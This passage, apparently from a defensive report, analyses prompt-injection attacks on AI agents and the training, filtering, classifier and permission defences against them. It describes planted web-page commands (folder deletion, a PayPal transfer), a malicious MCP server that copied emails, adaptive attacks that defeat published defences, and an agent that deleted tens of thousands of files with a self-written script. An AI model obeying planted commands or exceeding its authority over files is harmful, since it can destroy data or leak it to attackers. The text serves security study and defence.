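Michael Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used public archives to recover a malicious issue from 28 January. Its author had copied Khan's tests, which were in a public repository at the time. Bargury concludes with high confidence that this person stole the token and published the altered version. That is probably right, but Bargury inferred part of the link. Cline's account confirms the flaw and the misuse of the token but does not trace how the publisher obtained it.

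LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package several times and automated systems also download packages. Rizwan reports that nobody accessed user data and that Cline's own program was unchanged. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, who considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service.

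The harm was low only because of what the attacker chose to install. The attacker could have used the same token to release malware to everyone who installed or updated the program during those eight hours. Bargury thinks the attacker probably wanted to prove that the attack was possible.

### Commands on live web pages

Some public websites already contain commands aimed at visiting agents. Sewani searched for phrases typical of prompt injections and described ten examples in April 2026. One was a command to delete a folder and everything in it with administrator rights. Another gave a link and steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal.

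Sewani considers the payment command ready for immediate use in an attack, but he names no victim and no agent that obeyed it. The deletion command targeted one folder, which he takes to be a backup directory. On a computer without that folder, the command would probably delete nothing.

Several of the other examples don't look like serious attacks. One was a command to write a poem about corn, and another was a command to repeat the word "cows" in the summary. Site owners may have written these as jokes or as protests against AI companies that collect their pages. The examples show that people are putting commands on web pages, but counting them doesn't measure how many dangerous attackers there are.

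Another experiment tested whether agents inside real companies act on outside text. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 domains whose documentation for AI agents referred to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of these names and published harmless packages that sent them a signal when installed. In less than an hour, signals arrived from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed.

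Agents ran a stranger's code inside corporate networks because a web page mentioned it. Nobody injected a command, since the faulty references were already in the websites' own documentation, but a criminal could have registered the same names first.

### The Postmark package

In September 2025, a malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp stole copies of its users' emails. The server, an npm package, was presented as a way to connect agents to the email service Postmark. According to The Stack, Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. The security company Koi found that one line of code added in version 1.0.16 sent a hidden copy of every email to an address controlled by the package's developer.

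The harm came from the tool's code, not its description. An agent could call the email tool with the right recipient and message, and the code would add the extra copy. A scanner that read only descriptions would have found nothing, and even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have sent the emails. The case therefore isn't tool poisoning as defined earlier, although it involved a malicious MCP server.

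Koi guesses that the package exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. That assumes 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use, each at a different organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a little over 1,643 downloads before the package's removal, barely more than Koi assumes for a single week, so Koi's estimate is probably too high. Anyone who sent email through that version would have leaked it, but these accounts include no count of victims.

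### A deletion with no attacker

An agent can destroy files even when nobody is attacking it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's September 2026 claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that its author later deleted, and nobody has verified it.

The developer had asked the agent to rebuild a copy of a project. The existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script. That script had a safeguard against deleting linked folders, but it didn't cover folders nested inside them. The script removed 55,550 files from the live project, and an older copy replaced 7,332 of them. The deleted files included parts of the project's version history, which the developer might have used to recover the rest, and there was no separate backup.

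The agent noticed the mistake and told the developer right away, but the deletion was already complete and there was nothing left to restore from. Noticing in time made almost all the difference in the earlier example because that deletion was recoverable.

If the account is accurate, a malicious web page that got the same agent to run the same script would have done exactly the same damage, because the agent would have had the same authority over the same files. The formula for expected loss can include both causes:

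*L* = (*np* + *m*) × *d*

Here *m* is the expected number of equally harmful mistakes the agent makes on its own. Training a model to resist injection lowers *p* but may leave *m* unchanged. Reducing the damage from a wrong call lowers the loss from both injections and mistakes, so it can be worthwhile even if the developer doubts anyone will attack their agent.

### Why incident reports can't show frequency

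To estimate how often agents suffer such attacks, we would need to know how many agents with write tools read untrusted text, how many of those encounter an attack, and how many follow its instructions. Incident reports rarely include any of these numbers.

Scanning web pages can find attacks before anyone reports a victim. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how common injections are on web pages, what techniques they use and what they aim to do. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a Google search that drew on 2–3 billion crawled pages a month. But a count of malicious pages doesn't show how many agents visited them or what tools those agents had.

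The searches also miss attacks. Google concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums and left out social media, and neither Google nor Forcepoint could see the emails and private documents that office agents read. A search for typical phrases misses attacks worded differently and picks up many harmless pages, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

Incident reports are biased in both directions. Security companies found most of the cases described here, and they have a commercial reason to publish alarming ones. But thefts may go unreported because victims never notice them or keep quiet. A missing folder is easier to notice than a copied one, though its owner may blame the agent's carelessness, or their own, unless they still have a record of what the agent read before deleting it.

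None of these accounts includes a confirmed case of a prompt injection leading an agent to permanently destroy a victim's data. This is weak evidence that such attacks were uncommon up to October 2026. It doesn't show whether few attackers tried or the agents' defences stopped many attempts.

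## Training models to resist, and filtering what they read

Developers can try to stop an injection by training the model to ignore planted commands, or by adding software that filters what the model reads and checks the actions it proposes.

### Training on planted commands

Training starts with examples in which somebody has planted a command on purpose. For the office assistant, an example might contain a request to summarise the day's mail, an inbox result in which one email asks the reader to delete a folder, and the answer the developer wants: a summary, with no call to the delete tool. Write *x* for the whole context, including the planted command, and *y*⁺ for the wanted answer. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to minimise

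−log P(*y*⁺ | *x*)

which makes the wanted answer more likely. The developer also needs harmless examples, and some in which the user really does want the model to act on a colleague's email. Otherwise the model could score well by ignoring every request it finds in a document.

Training on the instruction hierarchy keeps the model's existing input format and roles. The developer writes examples that contain text in a higher-ranking role and text in a lower-ranking one. The target answer follows both texts if they are compatible, and only the higher-ranking text if they conflict.

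StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, changes the format so that queries and data go in separate slots, as Han explains. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer the query, whatever the data slot contains. The model learns this from examples, so the slots don't guarantee separation the way a database does.

SecAlign, a later method, changes the objective. It uses preference optimisation, in which each example has two answers: *y*⁺, which does what the user asked, and *y*⁻, which obeys the planted command. A common form of the loss is

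−log σ( β [ *r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻) ] ), with *r*(*y*) = log P(*y* | *x*) − log P₀(*y* | *x*)

P₀ is the model before this training, so *r* measures how much more likely training has made an answer. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap in *r* between the two answers affects the loss. The loss falls as the wanted answer becomes more likely relative to the unwanted one. This method trains the model directly against the wrong answer, which ordinary fine-tuning never shows it.

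### Training against an automated attacker

A fixed collection of attacks becomes outdated, and adding to it may not help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and suggests that a larger collection can contain many unnoticed repeats of the same attack.

Reinforcement learning can replace the collection with an attacker that learns. OpenAI does this with its attacking model, GPT-Red. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defending models are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. A defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to refuse everything. The input format stays the same, but the attacks get harder as the defenders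 improve.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI rebuilt the public competition's test and ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Its attacks succeeded in 84% of them. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of the AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real machine. It cut an item's price to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

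OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training since GPT-5.3. It reports that on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Attacks using forged reasoning succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. Scores for refusing harmless requests did not change, which suggests that the added resistance did not come from extra caution.

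These are OpenAI's own tests. In the most impressive result, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, the attacker it trained against. In the outside benchmark that Schneier quotes, indirect attacks succeeded against the same model 3.1% of the time on one attempt. Because the two tests use different kinds of attack, the gap doesn't show that the training was too narrow, but the 0.05% figure clearly can't be used to estimate how often indirect attacks succeed.

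Whether a model resists new attacks depends on what it has learned. According to Ye and colleagues, it may recognise that a passage came from a tool and ignore any command in it, however worded, or it may recognise a request for a file of passwords as a typical attack. A test made of known attacks can't distinguish the two approaches, and only the first should work on unfamiliar attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on the second, because human attackers often succeed against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

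### Filtering the input and checking the call

Filters leave the model as it is. Take the email from an earlier example, which asks the assistant to post the sales forecast to an outside address while the user has only asked for a summary. A developer could stop it at three points:

1. The inbox tool returns the email. Before the text enters the context, a classifier scores how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the software withholds the email.
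2. If the email gets through, another program removes any text that reads like an instruction to the assistant and passes on the rest.
3. If the model still proposes to post the forecast, a checker compares that call with the user's request. A summary gives no reason to send a file anywhere, so the software blocks the call.

The classifier in the first step is typically a small language model that its developer has fine-tuned on harmless text and known injections. DataSentinel, whose false alarms are disputed, instead gives a detector model the suspicious text and asks it to repeat a secret word while ignoring everything else. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text.

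Filtering instructions out of what an assistant reads is hard because the user may want it to follow some of them, such as a colleague's list of changes. A filter that keeps the list will also keep an attack written as a list of changes.

A milder alternative is to mark outside text and leave it in place. Spotlighting wraps, tags or encodes the data to signal its source to the model throughout. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with a separate detection product, Prompt Shields. Prompt sandwiching, an even simpler method, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

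The wording of a warning matters more than its presence. In Han's experiment with a malicious tool, the effective warning told the agent to inspect the tool's code and not to use the tool if it couldn't inspect it. A placeholder of the same length and format had almost no effect.

For the third step, MELON tests where a tool call came from. It runs the model normally and records the tool calls, then runs it again on the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise them. If the model makes the same call in both runs, the user's request can't be the reason for it, so the call probably came from text in the results. The drawback is that the model has to run twice.

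Anthropic uses filters at both ends of the process. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a system called Auto Mode, which has probes that look for injections in what Claude reads and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) also reports a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before execution. (A check on whether an action fits the task can still pass a call built on forged data, as the tests of AlignmentCheck showed.)

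### Missed attacks and blocked work

Lowering a filter's detection threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Because attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even when the false alarm rate is low.

Suppose a company's assistants read 100,000 emails a month and ten of them contain an injection. A filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. (All these numbers are invented.)

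| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 emails with an injection | 9 | 1 |
| 99,990 harmless emails | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

Only nine of about 1,009 flagged emails are attacks, or 0.9%. In general, if *b* is the share of emails that contain an attack, *c* the share of attacks the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless emails it flags,

P(attack | flagged) = *bc* / ( *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f* )

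If the company raises the threshold so that the filter flags 0.1% of harmless emails and catches 60% of attacks, the false alarms drop to about 100 a month, but four attacks now get through. A firm whose assistant can only write summaries might choose this higher threshold, while one whose assistant can make payments might accept more false alarms to stop more attacks.

Checking calls produces fewer false alarms because there is less to check. If those 100,000 emails lead to 2,000 legitimate calls to write tools, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of them interrupts 20. Checking calls can't prevent harm from a misleading summary, because the agent makes no write call.

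An attacker who learns how the filter works can reword the attack until the filter misses it, which lowers *c* but doesn't change *f*. If the catch rate in the example fell from 90% to 10%, the filter would stop one attack a month and still block about 1,000 legitimate emails.

### When the attacker knows the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the defences mainly target jailbreaks. The other ten are spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, StruQ, a version of SecAlign, DataSentinel, MELON and four classifiers.

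Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but their creators had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks or with automated methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used a loop that proposed several attacks, scored each against the defended system, and used the best to write the next batch. They ran versions based on gradients, reinforcement learning and search, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

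| Defence | Kind | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Marking text or repeating the request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training with separate slots | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on preferred answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Comparing two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

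The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign and as low as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. DataSentinel's creators had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the adapted attacks got past it every time. Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the defences, because they tested each one largely the way its creators had.

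Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful action as a company policy or as a required step before the user's task. This helps explain why the classifiers struggled, since a classifier that flagged such text would also flag a good deal of legitimate business writing.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A developer who has tested a new filter only with an automated attacker therefore doesn't know how well the filter will withstand a determined person.

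PIGuard stopped more attacks than the other classifiers. Nasr and colleagues call detectors, which are easy to add and can block unsophisticated attacks, "useful—but limited". The researchers see more promise in training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model. In image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way, and only training with continually generated attacks produced real resistance, though only to the kinds of attack it used. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red works this way.

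The experiment gave the attacker large advantages. Against the classifiers, the search received the detector's confidence score after every try, which the sender of an email would never see. Nasr and colleagues also assumed ample computing power. Their results show that an attacker with feedback and time can beat these defences. They did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so the results don't show how much effort or money a criminal would need.

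### What developers now report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports in its summary that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. When Anthropic tested the model as a coding and computer-use agent, it left out the extra safeguards it applies in production. The launch post, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", a slightly stronger claim than the one in the card's summary.

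These comparisons don't give rates, so the size of any improvement depends on the figures for Opus 5 and its predecessors. Anthropic published all the results below. The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a ranking.

| Model and setting | Attacker | Tries | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, mixed agent tasks | A set of 1,130 attacks | 1 | Apparently off | 0.2% |
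| Opus 5, mixed agent tasks | The same set | 15 | Apparently off | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | An adaptive attacking program | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | The same program | 1 | On | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Repeated attack | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Repeated attack | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The first two rows come from a benchmark with 28 scenarios. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored close to the maximum.

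VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, even without safeguards. The later Opus 4.8 failed 7.03% of single attempts in a different coding test, which used Gray Swan's adaptive attacker. A stronger attacker is at least as likely to explain the difference as a decline in how securely Anthropic's models code.

A model's resistance also varies with the setting. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8 in a browser before safeguards. In those tests, Anthropic had professional attackers target 129 web environments that it had kept out of training. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. The smaller model largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer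 use, mostly without production safeguards. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mainly in tasks that involved operating a graphical screen.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI published scores for its GPT-6 family of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. This is a secondhand account, and the headline scores don't show how many tries the attacker had or whether filters were on. If the scores count the share of attacks resisted, the model failed on nearly 3% of the indirect attacks, the kind that matters most to an agent reading a stranger's email.

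PromptArmor, a security company outside Google, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Even if that is true, it could mean that the model resists most attacks, that other benchmarks use old attacks, or that few people have tested the model yet.

#### Results of zero

In a browser test of 129 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with Auto Mode's safeguards on, compared with 3.7% without them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its title from this result. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic saying that layered defences reduce the attack success rate to about zero.

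The result is good, but 129 scenarios can't establish a rate of zero. If 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. That calculation applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes a commissioned test of Auto Mode in Claude Code in which no attacks succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. Heaton reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later used a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

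Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, released in November, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If suspicion makes a model more careful, it will perform better in tests than in everyday use.

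### Do lower rates raise the attacker's cost?

Developers can reasonably reply that an imperfect defence is worth having if it makes attackers work harder. Anthropic's figures from late 2025 support this. The company gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment, and 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The original safeguards only reduced this to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. If attempts were independent, the improved safeguards would raise the average number of tries per success from about 13 to about 71.

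Whether 71 tries is a serious obstacle depends on what each try costs. Even at the 0.2% rate for Opus 5, an attacker would need 500 tries on average, which would cost 50 cents if each try were an email that costs a tenth of a cent to send. With the safeguards on, an attacker with 200 tries still succeeded against Opus 4.6 more than half the time. In the public competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

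Under the earlier formula for expected loss, a tenfold drop in the attack's success rate cuts the loss tenfold, but an attacker can cancel that gain by sending ten times as many emails.

The reply is much stronger when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker beyond the expense of sending them. The sender of an email usually can't see how the assistant responded, so they can't use the response to improve the next attempt, as Nasr and colleagues did. A failed attempt may also expose the sender. But an attacker who can get the same model and a similar set of tools can make most of their failed attempts in private, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the real vending machine.

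A developer has some control over this. If the filter only drops a suspicious email, the attacker can try again immediately. If the software also blocks the sender after the second flagged email and alerts the company's security staff to the attack, the attacker needs a new address for every two attempts. False alarms limit how strict the blocking can be, since about 1,000 honest emails a month in the earlier example would also count against their senders.

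## Permissions, human approval and recovery

Training and filtering make it less likely that a malicious email fools the office assistant. Permissions limit the damage when one does. Ordinary software enforces these permissions, so the wording of an email can't change them.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent partly by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before it needs another, independent decision. With all four tools and the user's full access, the office assistant could send private files to a stranger and then permanently delete the originals. Several kinds of limits can make that worst case less severe.

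### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its current job requires. An agent summarizing the day's mail needs only the inbox tool. If the host leaves the other three tools out of the context and rejects any call to them, a malicious email can do little more than distort the summary. The host has to choose the tools before the inbox tool runs, because afterwards the email could influence the choice.

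If the user asks for a file that a colleague mentioned in an email, the assistant also needs the search tool. A read-only credential lets it search, but the file server will refuse any deletion, even if a fault in the host lets a delete call through. The current Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to list only the tools that a credential permits. It also requires the server to control access, so hiding the delete tool shouldn't be the only protection. However, a read-only credential doesn't prevent data theft if the assistant can post what it reads.

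When the task does include deleting, the host can use a narrowly scoped token. If the user asks the assistant to clear out old drafts, the token might cover only the drafts folder and expire after ten minutes. An email that tells the assistant to delete the forecasts folder would then fail, although the drafts would still be at risk. OpenAI recommends using short-lived credentials for each task and keeping longer-lived ones out of the agent's context, where an attacker could trick the model into revealing them.

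A sandbox is a restricted environment that controls which files a program can open and which computers it can contact. The assistant's file tools could run in a sandbox that holds a copy of one folder and has no network connection. Even if an attacker got the assistant to run code there, the code couldn't reach the user's passwords or the original files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that sandboxes take work to maintain. Someone has to configure each new ability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

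The last place to stop a harmful call is the system that carries it out. The file server could refuse to delete any folder that the company must keep for its auditors. The company's network could block posts to addresses that aren't on an approved list. These checks work only if the receiving system looks up the facts itself, as the flights server in the earlier example should have done. The file server, for example, can't rely on a field in which the agent reports that the user has approved the deletion.

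In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) count relying on the agent to restrain itself as a common error by server developers. They tested email, document and cryptocurrency tools with four models, and 31.9% of the attacks succeeded. They then added controls such as lists of permitted destinations. In one case, the original server had used an attacker's address taken from an image, and the hardened version blocked it. Their score for remaining risk fell from 15.31 to 6.09, but they calculated it from the tools and controls in each server, so it doesn't measure how many fewer attacks would succeed.

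Fixed rules can't catch every misuse of a permitted action. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription before it lapses, so that the agent's work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

It is also unclear who should build these controls. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on MCP by which component could stop each one first and which should act as a fallback. It describes the host as the last programmable control point before a tool runs. But most of the existing defences it maps are concentrated on the tools, with gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain. Framework makers had also rejected reports of missing checks on tool descriptions, so a developer shouldn't assume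 that another component provides the protection.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, offers a quick way to decide when an agent needs tighter limits. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state, meaning anything stored outside the model, or communicate externally.

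Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session. An agent that needs all three in the same session should run only under supervision, such as human approval. A new session starts with a fresh context.

Meta based the rule partly on the lethal trifecta, but property C is broader because it includes changing data as well as sending it out. An assistant that reads mail and deletes files but can't send anything passes the trifecta test. It still has all three of Meta's properties, because strangers write some of the mail, the mailbox and files are private, and deletion changes state, so the rule correctly calls for supervision.

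The developer could instead remove one property, following the options Meta gives for an email agent:

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only mail from trusted senders reaches the model | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| B | The assistant works on test data | Little, but it can't tidy the user's real files |
| C | The assistant proposes deletions and the user confirms them | The user approves without reading |

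The first option requires ordinary software to check the sender before the model sees the email, because a model can mistake a forged sender field for a real one.

Property B should cover any system whose damage would matter, whether or not it contains secrets. The rule can fail if a developer reads B more narrowly. For example, another assistant might read email sent to a public support address and be able to delete files from a folder of published brochures. Because nothing there is private, the developer might conclude that the assistant has only A and C. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's article, describes a diagram that labels any combination of two properties "Safe". Yet a malicious email could get this assistant to delete every brochure. Meta's example of an agent without B runs in a test environment, where an injection can do no meaningful harm.

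Meta also allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then gain that access after losing the ability to communicate. This prevents theft, but text from the web stays in the context. If the agent still has a delete tool, a command in that text could lead it to delete the private files. The switch prevents this only if it also removes every write tool. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim that it covers an agent's own mistakes.

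### Why a server's label is not a boundary

To apply such a rule, a host needs information about which tools change things, and MCP's annotations seem to provide it. Besides the read-only and destructive fields described earlier, one field marks a tool as safe to call again with the same arguments. Another marks a tool that deals with outside parties, who may be a source of untrusted content.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the Model Context Protocol's creators, raised an objection when reviewing the proposal, according to the protocol's maintainers. He wrote that the annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but he wondered how a client could use them knowing it couldn't. The maintainers settled on the rule described earlier, that clients must distrust annotations unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to that rule in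 the current specification.

A tool's publisher writes its read-only label, so the label can't serve as a security boundary against a dishonest publisher. If a host skips confirmation for read-only tools, a false read-only label removes the user's chance to refuse a deletion. Falsely labeling a read-only tool as one that makes changes does little harm, because it only adds an unnecessary confirmation. A host can therefore take extra precautions based on any server's labels, but should relax its precautions based on a label only if it has another reason to trust the server.

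The maintainers say most clients treat installing a server as trusting it, so a user who has installed a malicious server has already "trusted" its labels. An accurate label can also become outdated. OpenAI warns that a connector that only reads today may gain a write action in an update.

Annotations are still useful for deciding when to show a confirmation prompt, which is their most common use. In March, no Model Context Protocol (MCP) client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in approval prompts. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. An MCP interest group is now considering six proposals to change the annotations. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing where guarantees are needed.

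### How carefully people approve

Both Meta's rule and MCP's specification rely on a person to approve risky calls. The specification recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before calling it. Rashidi points out that approval screens may not show all the text the model reads.

Users also approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval.

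A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only one approval request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. And users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they think it unsafe.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the experiment measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading carefully, a problem often called approval fatigue.

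The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But the command was clearly dangerous, and subtler attacks would presumably be harder to spot.

Many users avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands to run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a common language such as Python, and so allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

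### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic's alternative is to let the classifier in auto mode decide. In August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

According to Anthropic's engineering account, a call passes through up to three checks:

1. Tools that can't change anything run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project folder and calls that the user's narrower rules allow.
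2. For any other call, a fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
3. If the fast check flags the call, the classifier looks again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. If a malicious email led the agent to post the sales forecast, the classifier would receive the user's request for a summary and a call that sends a file to an unknown address. It would not receive the email, so the email's text couldn't directly influence its decision.

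After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

Anthropic has published results on four sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | 5.7% missed |
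| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% missed |

The second row reports the most realistic test of dangerous actions, but that test recorded only about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the office assistant to tidy the drafts folder may not want it to permanently delete everything there.

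The classifier does worse when the danger is unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test in which the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions in a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases.

On the testers' commands, however, the classifier did much better than people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone, so a routine prompt after the classifier would have added almost nothing.

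Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier work. In the test of 72 injection scenarios mentioned earlier, no attacks succeeded against auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so there was almost no room for auto mode to improve the result.

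Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. OpenAI goes further, saying that a check by a model should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. The evidence supports using a classifier for routine calls, so that people see few enough prompts to read each one. A company should not rely solely on a classifier that misses a tenth of clearly dangerous commands, or solely on a tired user, to protect the only copy of its records.

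### What a useful prompt would show

OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The approval prompt should also show where the request came from, because researchers have gotten Claude Code to present an attacker's command to the user as a project maintainer's suggestion.

Suppose a malicious email leads the office assistant to call its delete tool. A prompt that only asks whether the file tool may run tells the user nothing useful. A better one would include:

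- **The exact target:** the "Forecasts 2026" folder, which contains 214 files.
- **The effect:** permanent deletion, with the last backup made on 3 September.
- **The source of the request:** the user asked for a summary of today's mail and didn't mention this folder. The assistant has since read 31 emails, nine of them from outside the company.

The host should take these details from the tool call, the file server and its own records, because an attacker who has fooled the model could also influence any explanation the model writes.

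The software can't determine which text caused the model to propose the call. It can only show what the model had read and whether the user had named the target. That information would be enough to make this deletion look suspicious, but it would help less if the user had asked the assistant to tidy up their files, because deleting a folder would then fit the request.

### Making damage reversible

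Some wrong calls will get through, so the developer should also plan how to undo them. The simplest measure is to have the assistant move items to a recoverable bin instead of permanently deleting them. The assistant must not be able to empty the bin, or an attacker could ask for that in a malicious email as well.

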